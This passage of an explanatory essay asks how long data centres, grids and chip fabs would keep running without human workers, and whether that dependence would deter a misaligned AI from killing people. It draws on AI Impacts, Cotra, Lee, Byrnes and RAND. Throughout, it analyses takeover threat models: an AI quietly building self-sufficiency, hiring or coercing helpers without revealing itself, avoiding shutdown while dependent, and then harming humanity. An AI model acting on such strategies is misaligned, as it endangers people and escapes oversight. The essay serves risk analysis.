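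His opponent answered that the generators would fail, leaving the AI without power within two weeks, and that people constantly maintain things that would otherwise stop working. Byrnes said he had included the solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. He acknowledged that many home solar systems shut down in a blackout, but thought a skilled engineer could get round this with car batteries and wires. The opponent said he had missed the assumption about solar power, and agreed that such an AI could slowly and painfully rebuild supply chains.

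Much of this disagreement is about how much computing the first very powerful AI systems would need. The opponent expected them to need far more than Byrnes expected. The table shows how much difference this makes, assuming a 400-watt solar panel averages 80 watts over day and night.

| Amount of computing | Continuous power | Solar panels needed |
|---|---|---|
| One recent GPU, with its share of a rack | 1.8 kilowatts | About 23 |
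| One rack of 72 GPUs | 130 kilowatts | About 1,600 |
| A site using all of Colossus's on-site power | 1.5 gigawatts | About 19 million |

One solar panel could run such a GPU for only about an hour a day, but the rooftop panels of two or three houses might run it continuously with batteries. Two robots could not maintain 19 million panels. Byrnes is probably right that one chip could run for years if something could repair its power supply, and his opponent is right that a large data centre on the grid would stop within days.

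Byrnes's version also assumes that the AI fits on one chip, but very large models in 2026 need several servers for each copy. It further assumes that the AI's robots can do delicate repairs. Byrnes noted that students had built cheap remote-controlled robots that could cook a meal, while Cotra and Lee's debate covers how hard it is for a robot to pick something up without crushing it.

Survivors could also keep a small site running. Two per cent of Americans is more than six million people, and if that many survived, a dozen with the right skills might run a small hydro plant and a few racks of servers, provided they had a reason to spend their time and electricity on computing.

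### Which inputs matter most

If nearly everyone died, how long computing lasted would depend far more on the power source and the amount of computing than on the size of the diesel tank. The table starts from the estimate of two to five days for a data centre on the American grid and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| None | 2 to 5 days |
| Twice as much diesel | 3 to 8 days |
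| Software switches off 90 per cent of the servers, and most of the generators, when the grid fails | 11 to 32 days |
| The site has its own solar panels and batteries | Weeks to months, perhaps a year or more |
| The AI needs only one chip with its own solar power, and robots can repair it | Years |

The third row assumes that fuel use falls in proportion to the number of servers and that the standby generators can run for that long.

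If half the workforce dies, how long computing lasts depends most on the share of trained workers who can be at work in the worst weeks. In the earlier example of ten plants that share their operators, a fall in that share from 55 to 45 per cent made failure very likely. Nobody can currently predict the share to within ten percentage points.

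## What does dependence on human workers mean for a misaligned AI?

If nearly everyone died, a typical American data centre would probably run for two to five days, and an AI that existed only in such buildings would stop when they did. A misaligned AI that plans far ahead and knows what it depends on would therefore probably have a strong reason to keep people alive, at least until it could do without them. This reasoning doesn't cover an AI that fails to plan far ahead or doesn't know what it depends on, and several of the cases people worry about are of this kind.

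### Why killing everyone might be suicide

AI Impacts makes this argument in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. TAI is short for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. The post answers Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who warned in 2022 that losing a conflict with a far more capable AI could be as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". AI Impacts points out that both sides can lose a conflict. Its reasoning goes roughly like this:

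1. The AI has long-term goals, and it has to keep running to pursue them.
2. Its hardware needs upkeep that only people provide.
3. If everyone died, that upkeep would end.
4. The AI could not take over the work before its hardware failed.
5. So killing everyone would defeat the AI's own goals.

The post says early on that murdering all humans "is suicide" for the AI. By the end, it says only that an AI "takes a risk" of destroying itself if it kills everyone without first making sure it can run its whole supply chain. The weaker claim is much easier to defend, because nobody can rule out that a very capable AI would find some way to survive.

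The second and third premises are well supported for large data centres on ordinary grids. AI Impacts writes more about chips than about electricity, but electricity is the more urgent problem, because an abandoned grid would probably go dark within a day or two, while GPUs last for years. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, which AI Impacts defends against three objections.

### Could the AI learn the work?

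A very capable AI might work out for itself how to run a power station or a fab. AI Impacts accepts that this is possible, but says the AI couldn't be confident of it without practical tests. If it killed everyone first, it would be risking its future on skills it had never used. Better robots would reduce the risk but not remove it, since even people with full use of their hands need years to learn a skilled trade.

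To see how bad the gamble could be, suppose the AI needs 100 separate skills, and each has the same chance of working at any one attempt, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that it masters all 100.

| Chance of success per attempt | One attempt at each skill | Up to three attempts at each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 90% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 99% |
| 99% | 37% | 99.99% |

The numbers are invented, but they show what the two sides disagree about. Even an AI that is nearly always right will probably die if a single failure is fatal, but it will probably succeed if it can try again. Some tasks allow many more attempts than others. An AI with a store of working GPUs could spend years learning to make new ones, but if the cooling failed, it might have only minutes before the chips switched off.

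Restarting a grid is somewhere in between. The trained crews who ended the Iberian blackout had help from neighbouring grids and still needed several attempts in places. An AI running on batteries and restarting a grid for the first time, on a continent with no power, would find it much harder.

One commenter on the AI Impacts post was "highly suspicious to the point of disbelief" that any human knowledge would be beyond a future AI, if the AI knew the knowledge had existed and could see and handle things as well as people can. That is plausible in the long run, but the commenter gave no timeframe, and TSMC's slow start in Arizona suggests that acquiring the knowledge could take years. The commenter also expected that the cheapest and quickest way for a greedy AI to become self-sufficient would involve keeping some people around, possibly for generations.

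### Could it practise first?

A misaligned AI could learn all the skills needed to replace human workers before it harmed anyone. AI Impacts replies that people would find it much easier to notice an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own electricity grid than to tell whether a very intelligent system is lying about its goals. A forum discussion, *One does not simply replace the humans*, also considers that people might discover the AI before it had built enough machinery to replace them.

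This reply is weaker than it looks, because people may notice the practice and welcome it. Chip makers and data-centre operators already use AI to find faults. If an AI offered to run a whole fab, the fab's owners might well pay for the training in order to make more chips.

In a January 2026 post, Cotra predicts that once AI can handle every part of its own production, AI companies, fabs and equipment makers will race to let it do so. She also allows that an AI could secretly manipulate or coerce some people into building what it needs, as happens in the AI 2027 scenario.

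Still, an AI that needs its own infrastructure has to build it in the physical world, where people can look for it. Cotra suggests asking how a misaligned AI would become self-sufficient, then watching for steps in that direction. This helps only if people can tell those steps apart from ordinary automation, and a fab that replaces its night shift with robots looks the same whether its owner or an AI had the idea.

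### Could it get people to help?

An AI without robots could persuade or force skilled workers to keep its hardware running. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard, and much harder than winning over a small, hand-picked group, because the AI would need the cooperation of everyone with an essential skill. Those people live in many countries and may have very different politics.

AI Impacts overstates, in one way, how hard it would be for a misaligned AI to get human help. Thousands of people already maintain the hardware that AI runs on, and they do it for wages, not because they share an AI's goals. An AI with money could presumably hire people on the same terms without telling them who the employer was. But wages work only while there is something to buy. After mass deaths, a technician might have a family to feed and little use for money, so the AI would lose its easiest way of getting help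 when it needed help most.

Cotra and Lee discuss a scenario in which the AI's human helpers need no expertise, because they wear cameras and earpieces and the AI tells them what to do with their hands. Cotra asked whether a thousand such people could sustain a population of AI systems. She then explained that she was imagining them alongside millions of robots, doing only the odd jobs the robots couldn't manage.

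Lee thought the number would be far higher, and at first suggested tens of millions. He argued that even if robots did 99 per cent of a task, someone would have to be there for the other 1 per cent, and that the tasks are scattered around the world. When pressed, he said he didn't know whether the answer was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. Neither offered a calculation, so the plausible range is from a few thousand people to a few hundred million.

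### An AI that rebuilds afterwards

A misaligned AI might not need to be sure it can replace the whole supply chain before it acts, although AI Impacts writes as if it would. It would survive if it could replace each thing it depends on before the existing supply ran out. It would need power within days and cooling repairs within weeks or months, but it might not need a working fab for many years. One commenter similarly argued that an AI with enough automated industry might have years to learn how to repair and expand it.

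The AI might also accept poor odds if it expected people to replace it with a different system, because it would have less to lose. AI Impacts calls the gamble an unacceptable risk to the AI's future, but that assumes the AI would have a good future if it didn't take the gamble.

These points weaken the fourth premise but don't refute it. The earliest deadlines are the hardest to meet, since an AI with no robots couldn't meet even the first. Cotra notes that an AI might have all the skills for self-sufficiency, but people might never have put it in charge of building and maintaining power stations. If everyone then died, it might struggle to build and deploy robots quickly enough, though she adds that it might find a creative solution.

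### A smaller AI needs less

The argument is even weaker if the AI needs very little computing. Steven Byrnes describes a hypothetical AI that runs on one solar-powered chip. It wouldn't need the grid, and it could scavenge used chips for years before it had to make any.

Byrnes also thinks an AI could make chips much more simply than people do. Today's supply chain is complicated partly because companies compete on cost. Electron-beam lithography, which draws a circuit directly onto the wafer with a beam of electrons, gives very fine detail and needs much simpler machines than ASML's. It is so slow that no company would build warehouses full of these machines to make ordinary processors, but an AI with no competitors and plenty of time might.

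A simpler lithography machine would remove only one of the bottlenecks a misaligned AI would face in making chips. The AI would still need pure silicon, chemicals and vacuum pumps, and would have to carry out many other process steps. If its robots build new robots from salvaged car parts, the new ones may be clumsier, so each generation could be worse at the work than the last.

### Looking at it from the AI's side

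The commenter who accused AI Impacts of overlooking partial fixes also had a broader complaint about its method, which was that the post lists what would go wrong for the AI without considering those problems from the perspective of an AI that wants to solve them.

This is a fair criticism. Switching off nine-tenths of the servers could make a data centre's diesel last for weeks instead of days, and that takes no robots and little ingenuity. A more intelligent system would presumably think of better ideas. But even with weeks of diesel left, the AI would face other problems. It would still have nobody to repair a leaking coolant pipe, for example.

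Another commenter objected that any AI able to kill everyone in an instant must already have made itself independent of human workers, because a system that competent would foresee the problem. This may be true of the extreme case Yudkowsky described, but it is doubtful as a general rule, because breaking things takes much less skill than running them. In Venezuela, unskilled workers reportedly wrecked generators and transformers they were trying to restart. An AI could do enormous damage long before it could run a power station, and the same commenter conceded that AI systems so far have had "very inhuman failure-modes".

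### What Yudkowsky and Soares expect

According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a new superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) would probably need humans at first.

*Foyle's Shortform* quotes an interviewee, apparently Yudkowsky, who would expect an AI to build its own infrastructure because "it will not want to be vulnerable in that way". While it still ran on human data centres, it would avoid doing anything that made people switch it off. This is close to what AI Impacts says a sensible AI would do. Both expect an AI with long-term goals to secure its own upkeep before it could safely do without people.

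They differ on how long that would take. Yudkowsky and Soares describe trees as "self-replicating factories that spin air into wood", and argue that an AI with a deep enough understanding of biochemistry could build self-replicating factories. Their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to work out how DNA produces living things. An AI with factories that grew like plants wouldn't need TSMC, ASML or gas lorry drivers.

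In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee thinks this is far too fast. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and that nobody, however clever, can predict the details of what comes out. Lee replies that the same is true of living organisms, so an AI would have to test its designs in real-world experiments, which are slow and often go wrong. One of his readers wondered whether a superintelligence would also have to spend a decade on planning applications for an extra 100 gigawatts, as a human developer would.

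Trees show that a self-replicating factory can run on sunlight, air, water and a few minerals, but not how long it would take to design one that could replace a data centre. Lee's point about experiments seems right, but it doesn't establish whether the experiments would take months or decades. The difference matters a great deal, because an AI that could free itself from human workers within months would have little reason to protect them for long.

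### RAND's fourth requirement

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the American research organisation RAND, reaches a similar conclusion about dependence. It examines whether an AI could wipe out humanity, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They ended up thinking that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible.

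The team identified four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would have to aim at extinction, control the relevant physical systems, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also need the "ability to survive and operate without human maintainers", in the words of the technology news site The Sociable. The team concluded that an AI missing any of the four would fail.

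RAND and AI Impacts give different reasons for the last requirement. AI Impacts says the AI must survive because it wants to go on pursuing its goals afterwards. RAND says the AI must survive to kill the people who would outlive the initial collapse of society. RAND's reason therefore applies even to an AI that doesn't care what happens to it. But RAND is only concerned with extinction, so an AI that stopped when the data centres did would have failed by its definition, even if most people were already dead.

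Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to. So the list shows which abilities an AI would need to cause human extinction, but it is little help in predicting how soon such an AI might exist.

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory disagrees with RAND's choice of threshold. It argues that an AI could take control of society without killing everyone, and could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. If so, the AI wouldn't need to manage without human maintainers at the start. People could go on running the power stations and fabs for decades while it built replacements for them. The AI would still have to meet RAND's requirement eventually, but by then people could no longer do much about it.

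### An AI that gets it wrong

The argument is about what would happen to an AI that killed everyone too soon. To predict that an AI won't do this, we also have to assume it knows how much it depends on people.

Even a capable AI could find it hard to know how much it still depends on human workers. A fab may depend on fewer than 30 people at a neighbouring gas plant, and a data centre may need someone to reconnect it to the grid after a brief fault. Few people outside those companies would think of either when listing what an AI needs. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the work in its own supply chain and nobody is sure how replaceable the last few humans are. An AI might share that uncertainty, or it might be confident in a wrong answer.

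One commenter on the AI Impacts post compares this kind of failure to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. In the commenter's story, a successor to ChaosGPT (a 2023 program that someone instructed to destroy humanity) acts the part of an evil AI without thinking through the consequences. It seizes enough computing, communications and power to do terrible damage. Later it needs maintenance and tries to call the people who do it, but nobody answers and the phones don't work.

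The commenter was looking for the weakest system that could do great harm, and thought such systems might arrive sooner than ones clever enough to protect their own interests. That seems reasonable. The AI in this story does destroy itself, as AI Impacts says it would, but that doesn't prevent the deaths it causes.

### An AI that doesn't plan ahead, or isn't in charge

An AI without long-term goals would have no particular reason to care whether its data centre was still running next year. AI Impacts accepts that its argument doesn't apply to such an AI, but adds that the usual case for expecting an AI to kill everyone would be weaker too. That case relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different long-term goals would all find it useful to gather resources and remove obstacles. An AI that only wanted to finish today's task would have much less reason to do either.

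A misaligned AI that depends on human workers has less reason to kill people, but it could still do so if it had a short-term goal that happened to be extremely destructive, or if it were indifferent to its own survival. AI Impacts notes that some people commit murder-suicide, and considers this a real problem, though a smaller one than killing to gain power.

The argument also doesn't apply to people who use AI to cause a pandemic. Dependence on human workers could hold back a misaligned AI, but if the AI does what its user wants, the user's motives are the ones that matter. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible might not care what happened to the power grid afterwards, or might never have thought about it.

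### Deaths short of extinction

Even a far-sighted AI that understood its dependence on human workers would have a reason to spare only the people it needed. Lee guesses that it would need tens of millions, and even a hundred million would be only a little over 1 per cent of the world's population.

An AI couldn't safely leave so small a margin, because it would need the right 1 per cent, in the right places, along with the people who supplied their food and water. Losing half the workforce at random would probably stop advanced chip production within weeks. An AI that wanted a steady supply of new chips would therefore have good reason to avoid any disaster on that scale.

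Dependence on human workers would constrain a misaligned AI much less if it could manage with the chips already in use, because the data centres that governments chose to protect might run for years even with half the workforce gone. A pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave enough workers to keep the AI's servers on. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take and keep control of the world while people still did key physical jobs for them.

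## When could AI run this infrastructure without people?

Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI will stop needing human workers. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance of it happening within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Production of humanoid robots is growing fast enough to fit Cotra's forecast, but there is very little public evidence of how long the robots can work before they break.

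### What counts as self-sufficient

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without people. The definition includes the chips the systems run on, the power stations and factories needed to make and run those chips, and the robots that maintain everything.

To be self-sufficient, AI systems would have to multiply as well as survive. At first they might make their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, make wafers and build data centres. To last for centuries, they would also need new sources of power and raw materials, and protection from rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Byrnes's solar-powered AI could run on scavenged chips for years, but it would count as self-sufficient only once it could make new ones.

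The definition also requires the machines to be in place already, because AI with the skill to run a power station would still need robots there. Cotra likes this requirement because she expects AI to be deployed soon after it becomes capable. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, and she argues that AI companies could also take over the work of slower suppliers.

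That argument is more convincing for chip design than for electricity. American law requires licensed operators at a nuclear reactor, however good the software is, and an AI company can't easily take over a national grid.

### A scale for automation

In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the path to full automation into three milestones. She starts from the claim that removing everyone from any major industry today would stop all its output. Modern farms have far more machinery than medieval ones, but the machines would sit idle without people.

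The table shows the scale with invented numbers. Output with both people and AI is 100.

| Milestone | What it means | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | Machines can't produce anything alone | 0 | 80 |
| Adequacy | Machines can just about produce something alone | 1 | 50 |
| Parity | Losing the AI hurts more than losing the people | 40 | 30 |
| Supremacy | Output rises if the people leave | 105 | 5 |

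Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner adds nothing to a strong chess program.

Cotra applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from power stations to fabs. She expects research to come first. She thought AI research was already very close to adequacy and might reach parity a couple of years after that, then supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would need much less data to learn a physical skill, so automating production would mainly require building enough robots and putting AI in enough places.

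AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives her median dates in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production. His own medians are early 2031 and late 2034, although his second milestone is harder because it includes winning wars.

Adequacy can't come later than parity. At parity, losing the AI does more damage than losing the people, so losing the people can't reduce output to zero. Cotra's dates therefore imply at least even odds that AI production will reach adequacy by mid-2032. Adequate production might still not be self-sufficient. For example, a chip industry might barely keep running for a year without people, then stop because no machine could replace a worn-out part.

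### Why the forecasts are so far apart

The gap mostly comes from Lee's doubt that there will be enough machines for AI to control. Cotra notes that Lee had said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary thinking ability within ten years.

Lee bases this on robots he has reported on. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots delivered lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profits slowed their spread. He draws a similar lesson from self-driving cars. Ten years ago Waymo's software could handle 99 per cent of situations, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 per cent.

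In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Cotra said that AI would probably outperform the best human experts at any remote computer work in the early 2030s. Such systems could have people build robots for them, and within perhaps a year or two they might be running the chip factories and gathering the raw materials.

Lee thinks current robot hands are far worse than human ones. A human hand has many touch sensors, and picking something up without crushing it takes the right amount of force. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what a human hand feels, so they can't train robots on that data. Others reply that different sensors could make up for this, as radar and lidar do for self-driving cars. Cotra suspects that software holds robots back more than their hands do. She wants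 to know whether $100 million could buy one excellent robot hand. If it could, the obstacle would be cost rather than missing knowledge.

Robots' hands may matter less than they seem to. Lee himself thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps if the machines they operate had bigger knobs.

**Durability.** This looks like a more serious obstacle. Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. For a business, that is expensive. For robots with no people to help them, it could be fatal. If a robot works for *M* hours on average between failures, and each failure takes *r* hours of robot labour to fix, the share of the fleet's working time that goes on repairing itself is

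r / M

Suppose repairing a robot takes 20 hours of robot work, including making the new part. Robots that fail once a week (168 hours) would spend 12 per cent of their time on repairs, which is manageable. Robots that fail once a day would spend 83 per cent, leaving little time for power stations. If they failed more than once every 20 hours, they couldn't keep themselves running. The 20-hour figure is invented, and the real one could be much higher if the robots also had to run the mines and factories that supply the parts.

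**Manufacturing.** Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first robot with all the necessary abilities and a fleet of 100 million to a billion. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study by the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They warn that this pace is probably anomalous because production started from almost nothing.

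The tightest limit found on humanoid robot production is the supply of precision reducers, gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year and a typical humanoid needs six, so even the entire supply would be enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year. Better hands would worsen the shortage, because Tesla's current Optimus robot has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied this, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

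If demand for humanoid robots took off at the end of 2027 because they had become really useful, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If annual production started at 3 to 10 million and then doubled every year, the total built would pass 100 million between late 2033 and mid-2035, and a billion between 2037 and late 2038. That is six to eleven years after the take-off, somewhat faster than Lee's 10 to 20. The annual doubling is an assumption, and the total doesn't subtract robots that wear out. On the other hand, Denain and Rivière don't account for robots helping to build more robots.

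Lee allows 10 to 20 of his fifty years for scaling up manufacturing, which leaves roughly 30 to 40 before anyone has a robot worth mass-producing. The main disagreement is therefore about when that robot will exist.

Cotra's forecast also depends on AI becoming much better at unfamiliar work, including work that relies on skills nobody has written down. She expects AI to do a new job badly at first and improve by trial and error, which could be slow in a chip factory.

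Lee also wonders whether machines can ever match some features of the human body, such as the way a cut finger heals. He points out that aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Cotra replies that a very capable AI might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks developing them could take decades.

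### How few people would be enough?

AI might need only a few people long before it can run without any. Lee thinks unskilled people following an AI's instructions through earpieces could keep it running a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

Cotra estimates a few thousand helpers and Lee tens of millions, partly because they disagree about how far the number can fall. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and Lee didn't object. If the true number is 20 million, machines would have to take over 99.995 per cent of the work to leave the equivalent of 1,000 full-time jobs. Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of a typical job, which would leave the equivalent of 200,000 to a million full-time jobs.

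Those totals are only right if the leftover work can be combined into full-time jobs, but someone needed for five minutes a day at a remote mine still has to live near it. An AI could reduce this problem by using fewer mines and simpler products, but dividing the total hours by the hours in a full-time job would still underestimate how many people are needed.

The number matters because a few thousand people are much easier to bribe, coerce or recruit than tens of millions, and easier to keep alive. An organisation with enough supplies could probably house a thousand on site, as New York's grid operator did with a much smaller crew, but tens of millions would need a working food system. Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain and count how many people could die today without affecting the AI. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

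### What robots could do in late 2026

Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even if they weren't very good, would show he was wrong. The number did rise rapidly in 2026, although sources disagree on the total. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives a count by the research company IDC. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives three more, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives the highest.

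| Who counted | Shipments, January to June 2026 | Area covered |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | World |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 | World |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | World |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | More than 30,000 | Chinese companies |
| Chinese industry committee | More than 40,000 | China |

The three research companies' figures are close to the earlier trend. If humanoid output doubled every six months and came to 16,000 in 2025, companies would have made about 5,300 in the first half of that year, 10,700 in the second and 21,300 in the first half of 2026. The two higher figures come from Chinese industry bodies, which may define a humanoid differently.

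Shipment figures don't show how buyers use the robots. Denain and Rivière say that most humanoids couldn't do much useful work, so people bought them mainly for research or marketing. The Chinese committee's report describes the industry as having moved from small trials to routine use, but cites the shipments as evidence. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) refers to robots on "trial factory lines".

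Western companies were also still testing humanoid robots. In June BMW was expanding its trials at factories in Spartanburg and Leipzig, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026). The logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

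The most useful figure for reliability comes from the robot maker Figure, which reported in September that its humanoids had completed 56 per cent of trials in 30 homes they had never seen before. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and a trial counted only if they finished the whole task. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9 per cent. This large improvement supports Cotra's view that better software can get much more out of existing robot bodies. But the robots still failed 44 per cent of the housework trials, so they aren't ready for repairs such as replacing a chiller pump.

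No robot maker seems to have published how many hours its humanoids work on average between failures in ordinary use. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can tell whether a fleet could keep itself in repair. Lee's sign has appeared in the sales figures, but the cost and repairability he also wanted to watch are still largely unknown.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about which machines would signal that people are becoming unnecessary. Lee expects companies to prefer specialised robots, with a person nearby to carry parts and make repairs, so he sees humanoids as the best warning. Cotra would count any machine that takes over a human task. Specialised robots are still far more common than humanoids. Manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, though Denain and Rivière found that output was doubling only about every eight years.

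Some infrastructure already runs with nobody on site, including wind farms, solar farms and many hydro plants. Some mines use driverless lorries. People still supervise all of these remotely and visit to make repairs. No power station or mine is known to have run for years without a human visit. Microsoft's servers on the seabed ran for two years without a visit, but they relied on power from shore. The time between visits would therefore be a better measure of progress than whether anyone works on site.
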